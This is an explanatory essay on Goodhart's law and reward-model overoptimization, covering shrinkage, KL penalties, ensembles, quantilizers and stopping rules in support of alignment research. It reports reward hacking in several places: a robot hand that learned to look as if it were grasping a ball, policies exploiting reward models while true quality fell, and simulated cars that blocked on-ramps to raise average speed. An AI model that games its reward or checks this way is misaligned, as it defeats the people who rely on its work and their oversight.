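The gap between score and true value grows from 0 to 2.29, but stopping at 10 options would reduce the true value by more than half and bring no benefit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* likewise finds only a weak form of the law when the errors are normally distributed, though heavy-tailed errors can behave very differently.

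Unequal noise can change the choice, as it changed the ranking of cities in the toxoplasmosis survey. With the same prior variance of 4:

| Option | Score | Noise variance | Shrunken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 1.5 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3.2 |

Option B is the better choice, even though Option A has the higher score. Ben-Haim (2020) notes in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* that combining estimates with prior information can change the recommendation.

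If the noisier options are also the ones furthest from the anchor, even a crude limit on distance helps. Suppose there are 500 options near the anchor with noise variance 1 and 500 far from it with noise variance 12. The option with the highest score is almost always a distant one, and its true value averages about 3.0. Choosing the highest-scoring nearby option instead raises that average to about 5.4. The distant options are just as good on average, but their scores are too noisy to identify the best ones reliably.

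### Optimizing against a reward model

A reward model is likely to be least reliable for responses unlike those in its training data, so its errors should tend to grow with distance from the reference policy. Researchers had often seen overoptimization, but collecting enough human judgements to measure it carefully was expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treated its scores as the goal.

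The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and checked with the gold model whether the responses had really improved.

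The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Individual prompts do not follow a smooth curve, however. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

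Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple formulas. In them, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial gold score is set to zero. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
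| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance where the gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. At d = 5, the responses would be no better than before optimization.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Neither formula described the proxy scores well.

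Larger proxy models had higher peaks. More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, as we would expect if variance is part of the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using 8,000 different comparisons once improved it substantially.

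Variance from a limited sample is probably not the only cause. A proxy with 12 million parameters may be unable to reproduce the judgements of a model 500 times its size, even with unlimited data, so some approximation error would remain. Optimization also produces responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would reward length even after extra length stopped helping.

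The fall in the gold score is evidence for this second problem. Gao and colleagues proved that the expected gold score would keep rising with the proxy score if the gold scores were normally distributed and the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. The gold score fell instead, so the errors must have been of some other kind. Gao and colleagues suggest that regressional failure reduces α, and that extremal failure is mostly responsible for β and the eventual decline.

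Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, so the penalty affected the gold score much like early stopping. At any given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

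This resembles the close match between ridge regression and early stopping in linear models. It also means the penalty did not help the policy find better responses at the same distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings. Their reinforcement learning method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves from a recent version of the policy, so training without a KL penalty was still somewhat restrained.

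The same KL divergence can represent different amounts of optimization. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also peaked at a larger divergence. A limit that works for one method may therefore be far too tight or too loose for another. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour considerably.

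The experiment also leaves out the noise in real human feedback that arises because labellers sometimes disagree with one another or change their minds. The gold model's labels were deterministic and always favoured the response with the higher score, even if the difference was tiny. Gao and colleagues tried choosing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier and they did not use this method.

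More importantly, the gold score was the goal by definition, so the labels had no target error. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their study. People may prefer a response that only appears to do what they want. In an earlier experiment they cite, a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A better model of those judgements would still have rewarded the trick. The curves show how far a policy can move before a proxy stops matching its labels, but not how far it can move before the labels stop matching what people want.

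### Later evidence

Experiments with human preferences show a similar pattern. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a language model against one reward model and checked the results with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second.

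This is a held-out test for a reward model. It can detect errors that depend on how the comparisons were split, but a preference for misleading responses would appear in both halves. The second reward model would therefore miss that target error, just as held-out survey answers missed the 17-point error in the vaccine estimate.

Lambert cites work showing that overoptimization also affects direct alignment algorithms, which train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. He adds that these algorithms let developers fix the KL distance in advance, which makes the trade-off easier to manage. Other researchers have tried to reduce overoptimization with constrained training or by combining several reward models.

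Lambert's account differs from the results of Gao and colleagues on two points. He writes that a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, whereas they found no measurable benefit beyond stopping sooner. He also lists larger language models as a possible remedy, because they can earn more reward at a shorter KL distance. But when Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold scores peaked at almost the same distance. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less from optimization.

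Lambert gives no experiment that settles either point. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model and mostly used standard training settings, so their results may not hold more widely. Developers can check by comparing runs with and without a penalty at the same KL distance, using fresh human judgements instead of the proxy score.

### Leaving out the penalty when rules check the answers

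Some training recipes from 2025 and 2026 drop the KL penalty for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, for example by comparing the final number with a known solution or running tests on the code. Unlike a reward model, such a program is not trained on a limited sample of responses. It applies the same rule however far the model has moved from the reference policy, so the usual reason for keeping the model close to that policy is much weaker.

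The penalty also has greater drawbacks in this setting. A model may need to write much longer solutions than it did before training, and the penalty discourages that change by keeping the model close to the reference policy. Developers must also run a copy of the reference model during training to calculate the penalty. If the penalty mostly acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, developers can get much of its benefit by testing the model on held-out problems to decide when to stop training.

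Dropping the penalty is safest when the developer wants only a correct answer. A set of tests may miss a bug, and faulty reasoning can produce a correct final number. A model optimized against such a check can learn to pass it without doing the task properly, and collecting more problems scored by the same check would not correct this.

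## When the target itself is wrong: what data and restraint leave in place

A faulty check is one example of a proxy with target error. More data cannot remove this error, but restraint can reduce the damage, sometimes by a lot. Restraint shrinks the answer, which helps if the proxy is too large and helps much less if it points in the wrong direction.

### Length and direction

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much weight a reward model should give to a response's accuracy and length. The right weights are 3 for accuracy and 0 for length, or g = (3, 0). But the people who compare responses tend to prefer long ones, so even unlimited comparisons from them would give the weights p = (3, 4).

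Each pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane, starting at the origin. The goal arrow g has length |g| = 3, the proxy arrow p has length |p| = 5, and the angle θ between them is about 53 degrees.

The developer has only a limited sample of comparisons. The resulting estimate equals p on average and has a total variance of V, which is the variances of the two weights added together. If the developer multiplies both weights by a factor c, as with the shrunken average, the expected squared distance from the goal is

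error = |cp − g|² + c²V

Multiplying out the first term gives

error = c²(|p|² + V) − 2c(p·g) + |g|²

where p·g is the sum of the products of matching weights, in this case 3 × 3 + 4 × 0 = 9. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best factor:

c = (p·g)/(|p|² + V)

With this factor, the error is |g|² − (p·g)²/(|p|² + V). More data make V smaller, which lowers this error, but only down to a limit. Since p·g equals |p||g| cos θ, the error that remains when V reaches zero is

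|g|²(1 − cos² θ) = |g|² sin² θ

The result does not depend on the length of p. If the labellers exaggerated every weight tenfold, multiplying by the right factor would undo the exaggeration completely. The angle remains, because multiplying an arrow by a positive number does not change its direction.

With unlimited data, the example gives these results:

| Factor c | Weights | Squared error against the goal |
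|---|---|---|
| 1 (full fit) | (3, 4) | 16 |
| 0.36 (best) | (1.08, 1.44) | 5.76 |
| 0 (no fit) | (0, 0) | 9 |

Fitting the labellers' preferences perfectly is worse than ignoring them. The best shrinkage factor, c = 0.36, does better than either because the bias from shrinking cancels part of the target error. It reduces the unwanted weight on length by 2.56, but it also reduces the weight on accuracy, which was already correct, by 1.92. Shrinking further would lose more on accuracy than it gains on length.

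If the anchor is some other point m, the same formulas hold with p − m and g − m in place of p and g. The remaining error is |g − m|² sin² θ, with θ measured from the anchor. This error is small whenever the anchor is close to the goal, even if the proxy points in a poor direction. An initial model that already behaves well is therefore a useful anchor for training on a flawed reward.

The limit applies to restraint that shrinks every weight by the same factor. Ridge regression and early stopping shrink each direction by a different amount, so they can change the arrow's direction. Suppose such a method keeps 0.9 of a well-measured weight and 0.5 of a poorly measured one. If the comparisons measure length poorly, the result is (2.7, 2), with an error of 4.09, which is below the limit of 5.76. If they measure accuracy poorly, the result is (1.5, 3.6), with an error of 15.21.

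The method shrinks each weight according to how precisely the data measure it, regardless of whether the weight belongs to the goal. Length is easy to see in a response and accuracy often is not, so developers may well face the second case. With more data, the method shrinks less in both directions, and the error approaches 16 either way.

Shrinking can also make a wrong target worse. Suppose the goal is g = (4, 0) and unlimited proxy data would give p = (2, 0), which has the right direction but half the weight. With V = 0, the best factor is 2, which doubles the estimate. A full fit has an error of 4, and shrinking it by half raises the error to 9 because the bias from shrinking adds to the target error. In this example, shrinking can reduce the error only if V is above 4.

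### Tuning restraint on proxy data

The best factor depends on the goal, which the developer cannot observe. Held-out comparisons cannot reveal it, because they come from the same labellers. They measure distance from p, so on average they favour the factor that minimizes |cp − p|² + c²V, which is

c = |p|²/(|p|² + V)

This is Rasmusen's formula for the shrunken average, applied to the wrong target. The table uses the first example again, with g = (3, 0) and p = (3, 4). Each row has four times as much data as the row above, except the last, which has unlimited data.

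| Variance V | Factor chosen on proxy data | Error against the proxy | Error against the goal | Lowest possible error against the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 8.35 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 7.38 |
| 6.25 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 14.6 | 6.41 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 5.76 |

More data makes the outcome worse. The error the developer can measure falls from 20 to 0, while the error against the goal rises from 10.4 to 16. When data is scarce, the developer has to shrink heavily because of noise, and this also happens to limit the damage from the labellers' preference for length. More data removes that reason to shrink, but the labellers still prefer length.

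The damage comes from using proxy data to decide how far to trust proxy data, not from the extra data themselves. In the last column, where the developer is assumed to know the right factor, the error falls as data accumulate.

Substituting the chosen factor into the error formula shows when this happens. The error against the goal becomes

|g|² + c(|p − g|² − |g|²)

As the data grow, c rises from 0 to 1, and the error changes linearly from |g|², the error of staying at the anchor, to |p − g|², the error of matching the proxy exactly. More data therefore hurt if the proxy's answer is further from the goal than the anchor is, and help if it is nearer. Even when more data help, they cannot reduce the error below |p − g|².

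In the understated example, the proxy is closer to the truth than the anchor is, so more data help. But choosing c by held-out comparison still shrinks the estimate too much. With V = 4, this method selects c = 0.5, which gives an error of 10, while no shrinkage would give 8. With unlimited data, it selects c = 1, although the best factor is 2.

### Paying for a measure that is slightly off

Economists derived the same formula for a different problem. An employer often cannot base pay on what an employee contributes, because no court could verify it, so the employer pays for a measurable stand-in instead. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes such measures by two properties. Distortion is a mismatch between the actions that raise the measure and the actions the employer values. Risk comes from events that affect the measure but that the employee cannot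 control.

*Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) retells Baker's example of a school system that gives standardized tests but does not pay teachers by the results. Suppose a teacher can put effort into teaching the subject or into drilling for the test. A unit of teaching effort adds 3 points to test scores and is worth 3 to the school, while a unit of drilling adds 4 points and is worth nothing to the school. The goal is again g = (3, 0), and the measure is p = (3, 4).

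The school pays a bonus of b per point. If efforts a₁ and a₂ cost the teacher (a₁² + a₂²)/2, the teacher does best by choosing efforts of 3b and 4b, so a larger bonus increases both in the same proportion. Scores also vary by chance, with variance σ², and a teacher who dislikes risk needs compensation for that. Adding up the value to both sides gives

b(p·g) − b²|p|²/2 − b²rσ²/2

where r measures the dislike of risk. The bonus that maximizes this total is

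b = (p·g)/(|p|² + rσ²) = |p||g| cos θ/(|p|² + rσ²)

This is the best shrinkage factor from before, with the cost of risk, rσ², in place of the variance V. Noise and distortion both lower the best bonus. It is 0.36 per point if the teacher does not mind risk, and 0.18 if rσ² = 25. A bonus of 1 per point would be worse than none, because the teacher would spend more effort on drilling than the extra teaching is worth.

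Reducing the noise in the scores raises the best bonus towards a limit of 0.36. At that limit, the arrangement produces a total value of 1.62, compared with 4.5 if the school could pay for teaching directly. The shortfall of 2.88 is half the squared error of 5.76 that no scaling could remove.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, covers the case without risk, where the best bonus is (|g|/|p|) cos θ. He calls the ratio of lengths "scaling" and the cosine "alignment". He also explains that a high correlation between a measure and the goal is not enough, because the value of an incentive depends on which actions it encourages. A division's earnings and its firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle adds noise to both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, so managers whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long run.

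The American retailer Sears once paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorized. Gibbons cites the scheme, which Sears abolished in 1992, as a case where mechanics misled customers into unnecessary repairs. Measuring repair profits more precisely would not have helped.

Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that a school that pays no bonus may still reward good scores with promotions or better classes, so removing the bonus does not always remove teachers' reason to drill for the test. They also found cases in which more distortion calls for a stronger bonus, because the employer needs it to draw effort away from even less useful work that career incentives reward. The simple formula assumes there are no such career incentives.

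An employer who knows how each action affects both the measure and the business can calculate the angle, but a developer with only preference labels cannot, because the labels reveal p but not g.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

The Delphi-Facebook vaccine survey, which Bradley and colleagues studied, came close to the bottom row of the earlier table, with almost no variance and a large target error. One week's 250,000 responses have a 95% margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, after allowing for the survey's weighting. The 17-point error in May 2021 was about 70 times that margin.

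Bradley and colleagues analyse the gap with a formula that splits the error of a survey average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the number of people in the population, n is the number of responses, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the population. The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across all adults between responding to the survey and being vaccinated. In a simple random sample, this correlation differs from zero only by chance.

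With 250,000 responses from about 255 million American adults, the second factor is about 32. When uptake is near half, σ is about 0.5. A correlation of just over 0.01 then produces a 17-point error. Such a correlation would look negligible in most research, but here the other two factors multiply it by 16.

The second factor in the formula falls as n grows, so collecting more responses would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same. But if the survey sends out twice as many invitations and the same kinds of people respond, the share of "yes" answers does not change. The error therefore stays the same, and ρ must rise to offset the fall in the second factor. In *Big data, big problems*, the survey's operators agree with Bradley and colleagues that a rise in ρ need not mean that the sampling method has changed.

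Shrinkage would have helped only if the analyst had another source of information. The estimate was a single percentage, so multiplying it by the right factor would have removed the whole error. However, the variance was tiny, so an analyst using held-out responses to choose the factor would have picked almost exactly 1. A factor calculated from official counts would also have gone out of date, because the error grew from a few points in January to 17 in mid-May.

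How the surveys found respondents made more difference than sample size. Axios-Ipsos, the small panel that came closest to the official count, recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. The Census Bureau's survey contacted people by text message and email, and could reach about 81% of households that way. It weighted its answers to correct for known differences in education and race between respondents and the population, but this was not enough, and its error was still nearly as large as Delphi-Facebook's.

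The size of a target error depends on the goal as well as the data. The survey's operators argue that it was much more useful for comparing places than for estimating national uptake, and that its effective sample size for deciding where to send resources was thousands or tens of thousands a week. An error that is the same in every state would indeed cancel out when states are compared.

Bradley and colleagues tested this by comparing how the states ranked in the survey estimates with how they ranked in the official counts. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement was 0.31 in March 2021 and 0.78 in May. The operators' defence therefore holds up fairly well for May but not for March.

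Surveys in other countries had similar problems. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two Indian surveys, one with about 25,000 responses a week and one with about 2,700. The larger survey overestimated first-dose uptake by 37 percentage points on average, and the smaller one by 14.

*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of adults under 60 against a benchmark. The typical error was 9.8 points, and 29 surveys missed by more than their margins of error, 24 of them too high. Pooling all 34 would have given a very precise estimate, but the errors would not have cancelled because most were in the same direction.

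### Averaging reward models that share an error

Developers sometimes combine several reward models into an ensemble and average their scores. If each model makes different mistakes, a response that exploits one model's mistake will not score well with the others, so the average will be more reliable.

Google researchers ran a large test of the idea in *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023). In pretraining, the first stage of training, they trained five language models on general text at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights and the text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

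The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, with 3 billion parameters, accuracy on a summarization task averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared under optimization. When two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to choose summaries. They measured how often a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the unoptimized language model. This win rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with one whose members were pretrained separately. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could make the same mistakes. A separate language model not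 trained on those data also preferred the ensembles' summaries.

The second part of the study looked for mistakes that all five models shared. On a different task, an assistant trained by reinforcement learning to be helpful increasingly answered in lists. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data and about 50% after training against the ensemble. The same happened after training against three of the five individual models. On the summarization task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which leaves fewer facts to get wrong.

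Some of these shared mistakes may not be target error. In the preference data, lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labellers showed no obvious preference for them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the models all extrapolated in the same way to answers far from their training data. All five were also trained on the same set of comparisons, so a chance pattern in that set would have affected all of them. More comparisons might therefore have fixed the problem with lists. The longer summaries are better explained by target error, since labellers did prefer slightly longer ones.

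An ensemble of this kind removes only the differences that come from random seeds. Whatever the members have in common survives averaging, whether it comes from the labels, the sample or the type of model. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. If each of J reward models has an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ, the variance of the average error is

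σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging twenty-five reduces it to 0.52. Adding more models can never bring it below 0.5, the variance from averaging just two models with independent errors.

The remaining error matters more as optimization gets stronger. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a developer picks the best of K responses, the ensemble score overstates the chosen response's quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where v is the variance of the average error. The proof assumes that very large errors are rare and excludes any error that is the same for all responses to a prompt, since it cannot affect the choice. With 1,000 responses, the bound is about 2.9 for the five models in the example and about 2.6 for infinitely many. With 10 responses, it is about 1.7 for five models, so choosing from fewer responses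 lowers the bound far more than adding models does.

Disagreement between the models does not reveal an error they all share. Suppose every model in an ensemble gives a response a score of 7. The response may deserve a 7, or it may deserve a 4 and every model may overrate it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell such cases apart without further assumptions, so the developer needs some outside measure of quality.

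If a developer subtracts one noisy outside judge's score from every model's score, the judge's random errors appear in all the differences and look like an error that the models share. This can make an ensemble seem worse than it is.

Later experiments used more varied models and found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. The reward was the average judgement of four models from different developers, including the model being trained. This average was smoother than a single model's reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Models from different developers evidently shared enough mistakes for training to exploit.

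Correcting known mistakes may not be enough either. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers listed the behaviours that a policy had used to exploit a reward model and trained a new reward model on examples of them. Its accuracy on test comparisons was about the same as before. When they optimized the policy against the new model, its reward kept rising while its score on a separate evaluation rose and then fell, as had happened with the old model. The policy had mostly found different ways to exploit the reward model. A reward model has far more than two weights, and correcting a few of them leaves many other ways for it to be wrong.

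Ensembles can still help despite these results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on average, and uses this to explain how averaging over training runs reduces reward hacking. The 2023 win rates show a real improvement of this kind. But the average of many training runs converges on whatever those runs have in common, which can still differ from the goal.

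### Bias and variance across repeated runs

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the bias-variance identity to study whether capable language models will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times, with different random seeds, and split its error into bias, which measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from run to run. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

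The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025, on science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and safety questionnaires. The clearest result was that variance accounts for a larger share of the error as models reason for longer or take more actions.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question. Variance made up a much larger share of the error in runs with more reasoning than the median than in shorter runs, although accuracy was similar.

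Model size had a less consistent effect. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models. On the hardest questions, that share tended to rise with size, but the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment with small models trained to imitate an optimization procedure step by step, bias fell faster than variance as model size increased.

Hägele and colleagues also tested averaging directly, by averaging o4-mini's answers to the same science question over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. Averaging repeated answers makes a model more consistent, but it doesn't correct any mistake the model makes on every run.

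Critics objected that the share of error due to variance does not show how much variance there is. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.06. The share due to variance rises from 25% to 75%, although the larger model's answers vary less and its total error is a fifth as large. A rising share therefore does not mean that a model is becoming more erratic, and a high share does not by itself mean that its consistent mistakes are rare or harmless.

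Hägele and colleagues state in a summary of the study that they care mainly about the composition of errors, not their frequency. That answers the objection as it applies to the measurements, but it gives less support to their suggestion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. The danger from a consistent wrong goal depends on the amount of bias and what the model does, and the share measures neither. A weak model can also give the same wrong answer every time because it lacks knowledge, which counts as bias even though it involves no goal.

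The study's terms also differ from the standard ones for fitting a rule to data. Hägele and colleagues keep the trained model fixed and measure variance from one run to another, not from one training sample to another. The same mistake can therefore fall under different terms:

| Source of the mistake | Across fresh training samples | Across repeated runs of one model |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers differently each time it runs | Not part of either term | Variance |
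| An accident of the training sample gives the model a fixed wrong belief | Variance | Bias |
| Restraint during training keeps the model from fitting a real pattern | Bias | Bias |
| The training labels record something other than the goal | Target error | Bias, if the correct answer reflects the goal |

More training data would help with the second mistake, and often with the third if the developer also loosens the restraint, but more data of the same kind would not help with the fourth. All three count as bias in the study, so knowing that a model's errors are mostly bias is not enough to choose a remedy.

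Hägele and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They divide bias into two gaps, one between the model's average behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what the developers intended. The second gap corresponds to target error. They believe it was negligible in their tasks, most of which have definite correct answers or tests, so their results do not measure it.

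They also expect it to become the largest part of the error where the training objective is poorly specified, because the other parts shrink as models become more capable. In the example of the two weights, a model could match the labellers' preferences exactly, give the same answer on every run, and still have a squared error of 16.

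## Restraint set by a limit on how wrong the target is

A developer who cannot measure target error may be able to assume a limit on it, such as the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal. Several methods use such a limit to calculate how much restraint to apply. Unlike a ridge penalty, which guards against noise, this restraint should stay the same however much proxy data the developer collects.

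### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one such method in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks the options by proxy score and takes the top-ranked ones until their probabilities under the reference policy add up to a chosen fraction q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to its reference probability. With q = 1, it imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring option that the reference policy ever chooses.

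MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the work, gives the example of a system that trades stocks for profit without taking into account whether it causes a crash. The reference policy might copy human traders, who would make a crash-causing trade once in 100,000 decisions. If that trade is the most profitable, a system that maximizes profit will make it every time.

A quantilizer gives each option in the top fraction a probability of π₀(y)/q, where π₀(y) is its reference probability, and gives the others zero. (It may include the last option only in part.) No option's probability Q(y) is therefore more than 1/q times its reference probability. If c(y) is the harm from option y, and harm is never negative, then

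sum of Q(y)c(y) ≤ (1/q) × sum of π₀(y)c(y)

Expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. With q = 0.01, a crash that has a 1 in 100,000 chance under the reference policy has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance. The proof does not use the scores, so the limit holds even if the proxy ranks the most harmful options first.

To choose q, the developer has to know how much harm, h, the reference policy does. If the developer will accept harm H, then q should be h/H. The limit is useless if the reference policy is often harmful. For example, if the policy does harm once in 20 decisions and q is 0.01, the limit on the chance of harm is 0.05/0.01 = 5, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

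Taylor also showed that no other method with the same limit on harm has a higher expected proxy score. Harm might come entirely from a single option, so a method that stays within the limit for every possible kind of harm cannot choose any option more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. A quantilizer chooses the highest-scoring options as often as this bound allows.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can choose an option only if that option is among the n samples, and the probability of that is at most nπ₀(y). Best-of-100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If scores follow a normal distribution, the quantilizer's choice scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on average, compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. A KL penalty sets no fixed limit on how much more likely an option can become than it was under π₀,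 because a high enough score can make even a very rare option likely.

The guarantee limits harm but does not ensure any benefit. The top 1% of options by proxy score may serve the goal no better than the rest, and a quantilizer cannot choose any option that the reference policy never chooses. MIRI notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of reference policy. It also works badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

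The limit also weakens over repeated decisions. Suppose a harm happens only after a particular sequence of five choices. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make each choice ten times as likely, so the whole sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. Using the quantilizer once to choose an entire five-step plan would restore the limit of 10, but the developer would then need a reference policy for whole plans.

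### Stopping before the goal can fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) assumes a limit on the angle between two reward functions, the proxy and the goal. The paper describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. A reward function gives a number for each action in each situation, and a policy's total reward is the sum of each number multiplied by the matching frequency. Each policy is then a point in space, and each reward function is an arrow. The total reward depends on how far the point lies in the arrow's direction.

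The possible policies fill a region with flat walls, because frequencies cannot be negative and have to add up correctly. Inside the region, training can move straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the goal reward if the angle between the proxy and the goal is less than 90 degrees. At a wall, training has to follow the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the goal reward.

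The labellers gave accuracy a weight of 3 and length a weight of 4, when the right weights were 3 and 0. Suppose a model divides its effort between accuracy and length, with a total of at most 1. Starting from zero effort, training adds 4 units of length for every 3 of accuracy. The model reaches that limit with about 0.43 units of accuracy and 0.57 of length, where the proxy reward is 3.57 and the goal reward is 1.29. After that, the proxy reward can rise only if the model exchanges accuracy for length. By the end of training, the proxy reward has risen to 4 and the goal reward has dropped to 0.

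The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let |p| be the length of the proxy arrow, θ the largest possible angle between proxy and goal, and φ the angle between the next step and the proxy. The step raises the proxy reward by |p| cos φ per unit of distance. Its angle to the goal is at most φ + θ, so the goal reward cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. Beyond that point, cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the next step would raise the proxy reward by less than

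|p| sin θ

per unit of distance. In the example, |p| is 5 and θ is about 53 degrees, which gives a threshold of 4. The proxy reward rises by 5 per unit of distance inside the region and by about 0.7 along the wall, so the rule stops training at the wall.

The developer has to know an upper limit on the angle. The rule then guarantees that training stops before any reward within that angle of the proxy starts to fall. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance only decreases along the path, which Karwowski and colleagues expect to be roughly true of most training methods, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case goal reward on the path. If the true angle is larger than the assumed limit, the rule may do no better than unrestrained optimization.

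The rule may stop training too early, while the goal reward is still rising. In the example, it stops at the wall whenever the assumed limit is above about 8 degrees. Suppose the right weights are 3 and 5, which are only 6 degrees from the proxy. Continuing along the wall would then raise the goal reward from 4.14 to 5, but a developer who assumed a limit of 10 degrees would miss this gain.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and mixed them in different proportions to make proxies at different angles from the goal. Across 30,400 results, the goal reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. In the other cases, full optimization gave the highest goal reward, so stopping early could not help. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it lost between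 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The losses were smaller when the angle was small.

The rule therefore suits tasks where a drop would be much worse than a missed improvement. It is hard to apply to large systems because a developer would have to estimate how often a policy takes each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues note that such estimates can be expensive and noisy.

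### Proxies that correlate with the goal

The angle-based method weights every situation equally, however rarely the reference policy reaches it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) instead assumes that the proxy and the goal have a correlation of r across the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Elsewhere, the two may differ by any amount.

In one simulation, a few automated cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when the automated cars behave like human drivers. But cars trained only to raise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation under normal driving did not reveal the problem.

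To derive a guarantee, first standardize both rewards by subtracting the reference policy's average and dividing by the standard deviation. Let P be the standardized proxy and G the standardized goal. Then

G = rP + √(1 − r²) W

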